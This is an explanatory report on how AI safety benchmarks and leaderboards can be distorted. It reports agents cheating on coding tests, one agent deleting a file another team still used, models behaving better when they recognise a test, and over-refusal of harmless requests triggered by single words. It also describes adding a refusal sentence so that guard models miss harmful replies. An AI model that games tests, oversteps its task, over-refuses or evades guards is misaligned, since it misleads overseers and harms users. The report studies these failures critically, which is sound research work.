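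Auditors have to decide case by case whether an agent cheated, and they can miss cheating in a long record. ImpossibleBench (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing existing coding tasks so that the tests contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that adds two numbers, while a test expects 2 + 2 to be 5. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so the share of tasks an agent passes is its cheating rate.

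According to NIST's summary, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. In one comparison that Kouremetis and colleagues cite, stricter instructions reduced cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%.

ImpossibleBench measures cheating precisely, but it can't show whether cheating changes a ranking, because every honest score on it is zero. Whether every pass is cheating is also debatable. Many real coding benchmarks have tests that require things the task doesn't mention, so an agent might reasonably treat the tests as the better guide to what the user wants.

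A test comes closer to normal use when agents can solve the task honestly but also have a planted, detectable opportunity to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds such opportunities to a well-known benchmark of coding and command-line work, so that software can identify the cheating automatically. Such a test could measure both how often a model cheats and how well it does without cheating.

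Cheating distorts a ranking less if more capable models cheat more, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relation between skill and cheating, and they report that the UK institute didn't either. The institute attributed much of the difference in cheating between models to how their developers had trained them to behave. If so, two equally skilled models can cheat at very different rates, and a leaderboard with exploitable tasks would rank the one that cheats more higher.

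### Whether newer models cheat less

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test put 20 models through 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data. In one scenario, described by Faisal, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

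In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5) but too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

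An informal test published in November had less favorable results. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a set of tasks designed to tempt agents to cheat, but calls the findings very tentative. The table combines results from all three sources to compare successive models from the same developer.

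| Models, older to newer | Share of runs with cheating (%) | Test |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 30.4, 43.5, 65.2 | Dreadnode, baseline |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 | 17.4, 56.5 | Dreadnode, baseline |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 56.5, 21.7 | Dreadnode, baseline |
| Claude Opus 5, 5.5 | 14.1, 4.1 | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 models | 62.8, 8.0 to 19.5 | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 5.2 | 57, 34 | peralice, one task |

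Anthropic's models cheated more with each new version for a while, and then less. The rise is less worrying than it looks, because Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 stopped cheating completely when they received the severe instruction. The later fall may partly reflect some models behaving better when they recognise a test. Fable 5.2's cheating rate on the task in the table fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, its GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another of its models.

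Even so, the Gray Swan results are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition steadily increases cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest cheating rates, and they also had the top models on Artificial Analysis's index in October. If leaderboards mainly rewarded cheating, their rates should have been among the highest. But Gray Swan measured cheating on its own scenarios, not in the runs that produced the leaderboard scores, and nobody knows what the rates would have been with less competition.

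Developers also compete for customers, who have good reason to avoid an agent that fakes its results or deletes a colleague's files. This pressure may reduce cheating even if competition for leaderboard rank encourages it.

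## Surface cues in tests of truthfulness and harmful requests

Safety tests check whether a model repeats common falsehoods, helps with dangerous requests or refuses harmless ones. People write them in much the same way as tests of ability, so they can contain the same kinds of artefact. An artefact affects the ranking only if some models gain more from it than others.

### Choosing the odd answer out

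TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin and colleagues introduced in 2021, has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. One is about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The true answer is that they pass through your digestive system, and a false one is that watermelons grow in your stomach. A model trained on text from the web can learn such falsehoods, and the largest early models were generally the least truthful.

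Lin and colleagues designed the test for written answers, so they collected several wordings of each right and wrong answer to compare responses with. They also used these wordings as options in a multiple-choice version with one right answer per question, which left many questions with two wrong options that meant the same thing.

The researcher Alex Turner showed how well someone could do by looking only at the options. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and two of its four options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one option can be right, so both must be wrong. Another trick is to choose the odd one out. In one example, most of the options describe drowning, falling into a lake or falling in love with your reflection, and the right answer is that nothing happens.

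Turner combined the tricks in a simple decision tree, which finds the options each trick leaves and guesses from the smaller set. By his count, it could get 79.6% of 256 questions right without seeing the questions, though he later said this might be slightly too high. Random guessing would get 22.4%, and GPT-4 had scored about 60% when it came out. In practice, the tree got about 67% right when a Google model judged which options each trick ruled out.

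This proves that the artefact existed, but not that the models ranked with TruthfulQA were using it. Lin and colleagues replied that earlier models probably had not used it much, because in their original method a model rated each option separately and so could not compare them. Others had since begun to show models all the options at once, which made the tricks possible.

Lin and colleagues then made a version with two options per question, the right answer and the wrong one that best expressed the misconception. Models performed similarly on the old and new versions, which suggests that the tricks had not affected the ranking much. Models that had relied on the tricks far more than others should have dropped in the ranking. Lin and colleagues also pointed out that nearly all the models scored higher with two options, but this is weak evidence, because guessing alone would get 50% right.

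### What the two-choice version still gives away

The new version has a different artefact. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that 25% of its true answers open with a negation such as "no", compared with 6% of the false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. They gave a simple classifier six features of each answer, including length, negations and hedging words such as "probably". Without the questions, it sorted 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

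This may not all be a flaw, since the questions are about misconceptions and "no" and "nothing happens" are often the natural truthful answers. But a model that had learned only to prefer negative answers would also score above chance, and it would be wrong whenever the correct answer was a surprising "yes".

A partial-input baseline can also be misleading on this test. Namjoo and colleagues report that Chandak and colleagues' small option-only model reached 83% on the two-choice version. Some of that accuracy probably comes from the knowledge the test is meant to measure, since a model can use the fact that watermelons don't grow in stomachs without seeing the question. The six-feature classifier has no such knowledge, so its 68.9% is better evidence of an artefact.

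To clean the test, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair of answers that most strengthened the pattern and retrained the classifier. They then put back any pairs that didn't strengthen it. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier got 52.2% of them right.

Fourteen open models finished in nearly the same order on the pruned test as on the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.915. Removing pairs at random also changes the ranking. Random sets of 476 pairs gave an average correlation of 0.961, and about 8% of them changed the order more than the pruning did, so there is no clear sign that the cue affected the ranking. But the models were small or old, and the study doesn't show whether today's leading models use the cue.

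Models trained on the test can learn the cue. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers built on nine language models to recognise true answers, then tried them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the features of a typical true one. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B got only 26.7% right, far worse than guessing, so it was evidently following the cue. It got 45.0% right when trained on the pruned test instead. Pruning clearly helped five of the nine classifiers on these pairs, but made no clear difference to any of them on pairs written in an ordinary style.

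HaluEval, a test of whether models can spot invented answers, has a much cruder artefact. In its question-answering part, invented answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. Given a random answer of each kind, the same six-feature method would rate the correct one higher 97% of the time. Another benchmark, HaluBench, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval, and these have the same artefact.

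### When a shortcut makes a model look more dangerous

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. A low score suggests that a model lacks this knowledge, so a shortcut that raises the score makes the model look less safe.

The biology questions contain several cues to the right answer. According to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the longest of the four options is right in 42% of the questions, and options such as "All of the above" are usually right. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models all chose the right option for 405 of the 1,273 biology questions without seeing the questions. If each had guessed independently, all three would have been right on about 20. The models may have used knowledge of biology rather than shortcuts to answer some of the 405.

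The shortcuts mainly cause problems for researchers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A model that has lost the knowledge can still guess some answers correctly from their form, so the removal looks less successful than it was. *Deep Ignorance* therefore also reports results on the other 868 questions. A developer who wanted a model to look safe would have no reason to train it to use these cues.

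### Guard models that mistake a refusal for safety

Many AI services use a guard model, a second model that reads a user's request and the main model's reply and classifies the reply as harmful or harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces a shortcut in these classifiers to how people collect the training data.

Developers train guards on examples of harmful and harmless replies. The harmless ones often come from models that refuse dangerous requests and the harmful ones from models without safety training, so the data rarely includes harmful replies that begin with a refusal. WildGuardMix, a widely used collection, has 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, and none is labelled harmful. In another collection, GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A guard trained on such data can do well by treating refusal wording as a sign that a reply is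 safe.

To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to each of 282 harmful replies, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They tried three such sentences and counted how often at least one changed a guard model's label from harmful to harmless. For WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, this happened with 37.7% of the replies. Three sentences that were not refusals changed its label on only 0.7%, so the extra text alone can't explain the failures.

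Two guards trained on the broader Aegis2 collection were wrong far less often, at 5.6% and 4.9%. Sentences that were not refusals affected them almost as much as refusals did. Aegis2 includes 5,200 extra harmless replies, and many of these explain a danger or offer other help instead of just refusing. This fits the idea that the training data caused the shortcut, although the guards also differ in other ways.

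WildGuard detected only 67.4% of the harmful replies originally, and adding a refusal sentence made it miss more than half of the ones it had detected. Subtracting these failures from the original detection rate gives the share of harmful replies that each guard still detected after each of the three sentences was added.

| Guard model | Training data | Caught originally (%) | Missed after a refusal was added (%) | Still caught (%) |
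|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard, large | not disclosed | 81.2 | 6.0 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | not disclosed | 76.6 | 8.9 | 67.7 |
| GuardReasoner, large | GR-Train | 75.5 | 16.0 | 59.6 |
| GuardReasoner, small | GR-Train | 74.1 | 21.7 | 52.4 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard | Aegis2 | 71.3 | 5.6 | 65.7 |
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 67.4 | 37.7 | 29.7 |
| Nemotron Content Safety | based on Aegis2 | 64.9 | 4.9 | 60.0 |
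| LlamaGuard3, small | not disclosed | 64.2 | 18.1 | 46.1 |
| LlamaGuard3, large | not disclosed | 62.4 | 6.4 | 56.0 |

The top two guards keep their places, but WildGuard falls from sixth to last, and both guards trained on Aegis2 rise. Guards a few points apart could easily swap places by chance, but WildGuard's fall is too large for that. WildGuard had ranked above both Aegis2 guards on the usual combined score, which also counts false alarms, so a buyer who relied on that score could have chosen a guard with a serious weakness. But Feng and colleagues added the refusals themselves, so these figures don't show how often guards miss harmful replies in normal use.

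They also repaired most of the damage without retraining, by finding and switching off a small set of components in each guard that carried the shortcut. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while ordinary detection hardly changed. The guards also remained about as good at recognising real refusals, so the shortcut is at least partly separate from that skill.

Many safety benchmarks use a language model to judge replies, so the same weakness can affect their scores. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that an apology at the start of a reply could shift some judges' preferences by up to 98%. Such a judge could rank models that apologise more as safer, even when their replies are just as harmful.

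### How harmless words come to trigger refusals

Models can also learn shortcuts when deciding whether to refuse. Safety training typically shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pretend to be customers. The fraud is the reason to refuse, but the request also contains ordinary phrases such as "create a video" and "Can you help me". A model trained to refuse the whole request may also learn to associate these phrases with refusal.

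Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests as harmless ones, keeping as much of the wording as possible. They then gave safety training to a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything. Before the training, it refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all the rewrites. When the training also included ordinary harmless requests, it refused 71% of the rewrites, but only 45% after GPT-4o had reworded them to be much less like the harmful originals. The model was therefore responding partly to how closely a request resembled its harmful training examples, even when the request was harmless.

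They next compared two kinds of harmless training data. One set had about 22,000 instructions from Alpaca, a general collection. The other had only 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, which teach the model that the words left unchanged are not a reason to refuse.

| Test | Before safety training (%) | Trained with general harmless data (%) | Trained with matched harmless data (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
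| *Harmless requests refused* | | | |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database queries | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 10 | 96 | 56 |
| OR-Bench, difficult part | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| *Harmful requests not refused* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful part | 80 | 0 | 3 |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6 | 0 | 2.1 |

A ranking based only on the harmful requests would put the model trained with general data first on all three tests, although it refuses nearly every mathematics problem. The safety score clearly favours a model that uses a shortcut, but the researchers had trained both models for the experiment, and real developers would notice a chatbot that refused to do arithmetic. The effect was also weaker for a Qwen model, which refused 30% of the mathematics problems after training with general data.

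Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, such as apologies. This method allows a shortcut, because a reply that apologised and then gave harmful help would count as a refusal. The matched data solved only part of the problem, since the model still refused more than half of the difficult harmless requests.

### Refusals that depend on a single word

The effect also appears in models that already have their developers' safety training. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, collected harmless requests that eight open models tended to refuse. In each request they replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that they expected to have no effect changed the rate by at most 2 points.

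Another experiment added an unrelated alarming word to 20 harmless requests that one of the models almost never refused. Refusals were 37 points higher than when a neutral word was added. The model nearly always treated the extra word as part of the request.

The synonym experiment kept the meaning of the request the same, so the change in refusals shows that the models use the cue. They also seem to rely on it to different degrees, so a benchmark with many alarming words could penalise some models more than others. This comparison is rough, though, because each model was tested on the requests it had refused. Zhang and colleagues recommend controlling the vocabulary of safety tests, since a model's refusal rate depends partly on which words the test's makers chose. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a case in which the same model refused between 13% and 58% of harmless requests, depending on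 the benchmark.

### What AdvBench and HarmBench measure

AdvBench and HarmBench are two of the most widely used collections of harmful requests. AdvBench's makers built its set of 520 short requests to study attacks on models, but many researchers have since used it as an ordinary test of refusal. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes that only the makers decided which requests were harmful, and that they found that safety-trained models refused nearly all of the plain requests. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that models' scores on both AdvBench and HarmBench depend heavily on overtly alarming wording, so a high score is weak evidence that a model recognises harmful intent.

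Many of AdvBench's requests are also redundant. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of them are nearly identical to at least one other. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse its near-copies, so the copies add little information about how safe the model is.

HarmBench has a further problem, because it measures several things at once. About half of its requests ask directly for something harmful, a quarter put the request in a longer text, and a quarter ask for copyrighted material. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the results of 81 models. In the simplest version of their analysis, the chance that a model passes an item is

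P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty and a is how strongly the result depends on that tendency. They fitted this formula to most of the results and used it to predict the rest. The prediction error, measured by log loss, was 0.470. A more flexible formula with a single tendency reduced it to 0.322, and giving each model a separate tendency for each of the three kinds of request reduced it to 0.258.

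A model can rise in the HarmBench ranking by refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, without getting better at refusing dangerous requests. HarmBench's makers included copyright deliberately, so this is not a shortcut, but it limits how well the ranking measures refusal of dangerous requests. On three other sets of harmful requests in the same evaluation suite, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which left little room to tell them apart.

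*SSP-Bench* (2026) combined nine safety tests into one ranking of 24 models. That ranking had almost no correlation with one based on newly generated harmful requests (rank correlation −0.016). When the combined ranking used only the refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.67. Mixing different abilities into one score distorted the ranking far more than the choice of harmful requests did.

### Whether the safety rankings are right

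The scoring method can also change a safety ranking. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested 13 open models on five safety benchmarks, pairing each benchmark's requests with each benchmark's scoring method. On one set of requests, the benchmark's own scorer classed 97% of the replies as unsafe, while a scorer with a stricter definition of harm classed about 12% of the same replies that way. Changing the scorer generally affected a model's result more than changing the requests did, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this as suggestive because they tested only 13 models.

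The safest and least safe models stayed near the top and bottom of the ranking, but one in the middle moved by nine places. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it judged six models' replies to HarmBench using 12 wordings of the judging instructions. The order of the middle models varied, but the safest and least safe models rarely changed places. *SafetyRepro* (2026) produced all six possible orders of three small models on XSTest, a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, by changing only the test's settings.

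None of these three studies removed a known cue, so they show that safety rankings can be fragile but not that shortcuts decided them. A fair test would keep the task and wording the same and change only how dangerous the request is. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) came close, with 141 biology requests in 47 matched sets of three. Each set described the same kind of protein-design task for a protein from a harmless human source, one from a riskier organism and one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins.

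The 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the requests. Weidener and colleagues then scored how well each model distinguished the levels of risk, using

J = share of high-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

A model scores zero if it refuses every request or none. xAI's Grok 4.20 came first with 0.787, although it was seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the high-risk requests.

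A ranking by refusal rate would therefore have rewarded models that refuse indiscriminately. It is less clear that J identifies the safest model, because the risk levels came from official lists of organisms and toxins, and a request about a listed organism can be legitimate research. A model might also earn a high J by recognising the names of dangerous organisms without judging what the user wants to do.

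## Whether developers compete on safety scores and what that rewards

A flaw in a safety test can influence developers only if they benefit from a good score. Several public rankings now compare models or companies on safety, but the best-documented pressure to score well comes from tests that developers set for themselves before a release.

### Public safety rankings

Three safety rankings were prominent in 2025. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, and Stanford researchers run HELM Safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index.

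| Ranking | What it compares | How it scores | Hidden test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Chat models | Software judges replies to risky requests and assigns one of five grades | Yes, apart from a practice set |
| HELM Safety | Language models | Average over five existing safety benchmarks | No |
| AI Safety Index | Companies | Outside experts grade safety practices from A to F | No fixed test |

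AILuminate grades a model mostly by comparing its rate of unsafe replies with that of reference models. Because the grades are broad, developers have little reason to pursue a tiny lead unless a model is near the boundary between two grades. The AI Safety Index also covers company policies, so a company can improve its grade without changing any model.

There is little public evidence that developers build models to climb these rankings, or that customers consult them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) began with a result from the company's own framework for dangerous capabilities.

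### A pass mark instead of a rank

A ranking rewards a developer for beating its rivals, while a pass mark rewards it for reaching a set standard. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope of an authorised task and the other on reporting what it had done. A safety test can therefore lead a developer to cancel a major release, which no public safety ranking is known to have done.

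A pass mark also gives developers a reason to pass the test without making the model safer. Suppose a model may fail at most 5 of 100 test scenarios. A version that would fail 8% of all such scenarios has an 18% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tries five equally unsafe versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The developer could also train on scenarios like the ones the model failed, which may not improve its behaviour elsewhere. Once a model has passed, the mark gives developers no further reason to make it safer.

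In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously but objects to a private company making such decisions. A company that sets the standard, runs the test and loses money if the model fails could also lower the standard, though OpenAI didn't do so here. Its next Astra model, GPT-6.2, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's private scenarios, so it is less likely to have merely learned to pass OpenAI's own tests. But Gray Swan gave no figure for GPT-6.1, so the improvement between the two models is unknown.

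Tests for dangerous capabilities create the opposite incentive, because a high score brings extra safety work and restrictions. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later, after strengthening the protections against harmful cyber use. A developer that wanted to avoid this extra work could test less thoroughly and find less. OpenAI instead announced the result, although a company may also benefit from advertising how capable its model is.

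### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A developer may also improve its safety scores just by building a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this could happen. They collected 26 chat models' results on 12 ability tests and used principal component analysis to combine them into one capability score. The method finds the weighted sum of test results that varies most between models. If B is a table of standardised results, with one row per model and one column per test, and v is the list of weights, the capability scores are

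Bv.

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Ren and colleagues then adjusted the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between each score and this number.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8 |
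| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2 |
| HarmBench with human-written attacks | Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | −31.4 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5 |

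For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability. A developer could train a larger model, leave its safety training unchanged, and advertise the higher TruthfulQA score as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, even when the developer doesn't intend to mislead.

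One example from Ren and colleagues is BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that picks someone is probably relying on a stereotype. Others supply that information, so they mostly test reading comprehension. BBQ includes these for comparison, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless used the reading comprehension questions as a safety metric.

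Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows how a scoring formula can mix safety with ability. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with lower scores better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are

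0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

On this measure, the more accurate model looks better calibrated even though it isn't. Across chat models, the measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for one that isolates calibration error.

But a high correlation with capability doesn't make a safety test invalid. A more capable model may really be more truthful, and its users benefit whatever the cause. The score and the ranking would then be right, but it would be a mistake to credit the developer with special work on safety. Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with research effort, which they argue should go to problems that won't disappear as models improve. They also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would have one too.

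The choice of models also matters. The models tested ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. Across such a wide range, differences in general ability can largely determine many safety scores that would depend much more on safety training among equally capable models.

When a safety score is negatively correlated with capability, ordinary progress makes a model look less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that someone might judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design weapons. A developer competing on such a score would have to limit the model's dangerous knowledge or make that knowledge harder for users to obtain.

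### What later studies found

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a similar check on tests of AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is safe or unsafe. Models' usual R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test. But the share of safe records they correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU scores. The scoring formula can therefore affect whether a safety test appears to measure ability.

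The usual R-Judge score also has an obvious shortcut. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models that gave enough valid answers. A leaderboard would rank it above those five, even though they could all distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent and the program cannot. Nobody has shown that a developer exploited this. Scoring each model by the average of its accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records would prevent the problem, because the program would then score 0.5.

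Another test, AgentHarm, counts a harmful task as safely handled if the agent tries it and fails. The small Llama 3.1 8B model had the highest AgentHarm safety score in the main comparison, 0.89, but recognised only 4% of safe records as safe on R-Judge. Its AgentHarm score doesn't show whether it used good judgement in refusing harmful tasks or lacked the ability to complete them. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 24 of 40 agent-safety benchmarks measure only safety, so they don't penalise an agent that avoids harm by being useless.

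Wang and colleagues also found that their results depended heavily on which models they included. Among 21 models, more capable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. With 40 models, the correlation was −0.16. On tests of resistance to attacks that bypass safety training, the correlation rose from 0.08 with 21 models to 0.34 with 41. These changes could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to treat a correlation from a few dozen models as a fixed property of a test.

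Models with similar general ability also differed in safety depending on who made them. After adjusting for ability, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in the blackmail tests and more than half in the attack tests. The comparison included only a few models per developer and adjusted for knowledge but not for skill at using tools. Still, the result suggests that competition on safety could reward something other than general ability.

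### Whether reward-model leaders train better models

Reward models are the nearest direct test of what competition on alignment scores produces. They grade another model's answers, and developers use the grades to train that model towards the answers people want. RewardBench, a leaderboard launched in 2024, ranks reward models by how often they score the better of two answers higher in chat, reasoning and safety. Only part of RewardBench concerns safety, so it is a closer parallel for alignment training than for the safety of finished models.

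*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its questions are new and come from real users, and most sections offer one good answer and three bad ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports several leading models' scores on both benchmarks and on PPE, which tests how well a model predicts people's votes on Chatbot Arena.

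| Model | RewardBench (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) | Votes predicted in PPE (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 |
| LDL-Reward 27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 62.4 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 94.3 | 75.3 | 63.6 |
| Nemotron 70B | 93.9 | 76.7 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 62.2 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 60.6 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 56.3 | 61.0 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 89.0 | 64.8 | 59.2 |
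| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 64.7 | 67.3 |

The first eight are specialised reward models, and they ranked in a fairly similar order on the two versions of RewardBench (rank correlation 0.81). The top four were the same on both, but LDL-Reward fell from second to fourth and Nemotron rose from fourth to first.

The two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored below all eight specialised models on RewardBench but above them all on PPE. This would be expected if developers had tuned the specialised models to RewardBench, but it could also be because the tests measure different things. Liu and colleagues, who make reward models, found that improvements on RewardBench from about 80% to more than 90% often did not carry over to other tests. They also report that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

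Malik and colleagues suspected that some models were overfitted to the first RewardBench. Scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own. However, the team's models included some deliberately bad ones, and a wide range of quality makes scores on two tests agree more closely.

They then used 17 reward models to train copies of the same language model, which averaged 54.1 on a set of ability tests before training.

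| Reward models used | RewardBench 2 score (%) | Trained model's average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nine decent or good ones from the same model family | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three poor ones from the same family | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two from the same family, trained on different questions | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from a different starting model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

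Language models trained with the three highest-scoring reward models improved less than those trained with the nine decent or good ones from the same family. The highest-scoring reward model raised the language model's average by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 55.6% raised it by 6.6, so a developer who picked the leader would have trained a worse model.

RewardBench 2 scores were a misleading guide to a reward model's value for training because of a mismatch between the reward model and the model it was training, not because of a shortcut in the benchmark. The scores did reflect skill at grading answers. When 113 reward models only had to pick the best of 16 written answers, their scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87.

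An earlier experiment found a worse result for the first RewardBench. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different popular reward model, and collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce copies that voters liked less. Four copies scored below the original model, though by no more than 6 points, which is within the margin of error.

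All nine reward models were chosen from popular and high-performing ones, so small differences in their RewardBench scores may have meant little. Frick and colleagues were also presenting PPE as a rival benchmark, and several of them had helped make Athene, the reward-model family that took the top two places. Voters didn't know which copy they were judging, so the votes were probably fair.

### Safety tests that models recognise

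A well-written safety test can mislead if models recognise it and behave better than usual. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness and "verbalized metagaming", in which a model considers in its written reasoning how it will be graded or rewarded. Reading that reasoning reveals only some cases of evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. It also clarified which tests it had created after training, since a model may have learned to recognise scenarios like those it trained on.

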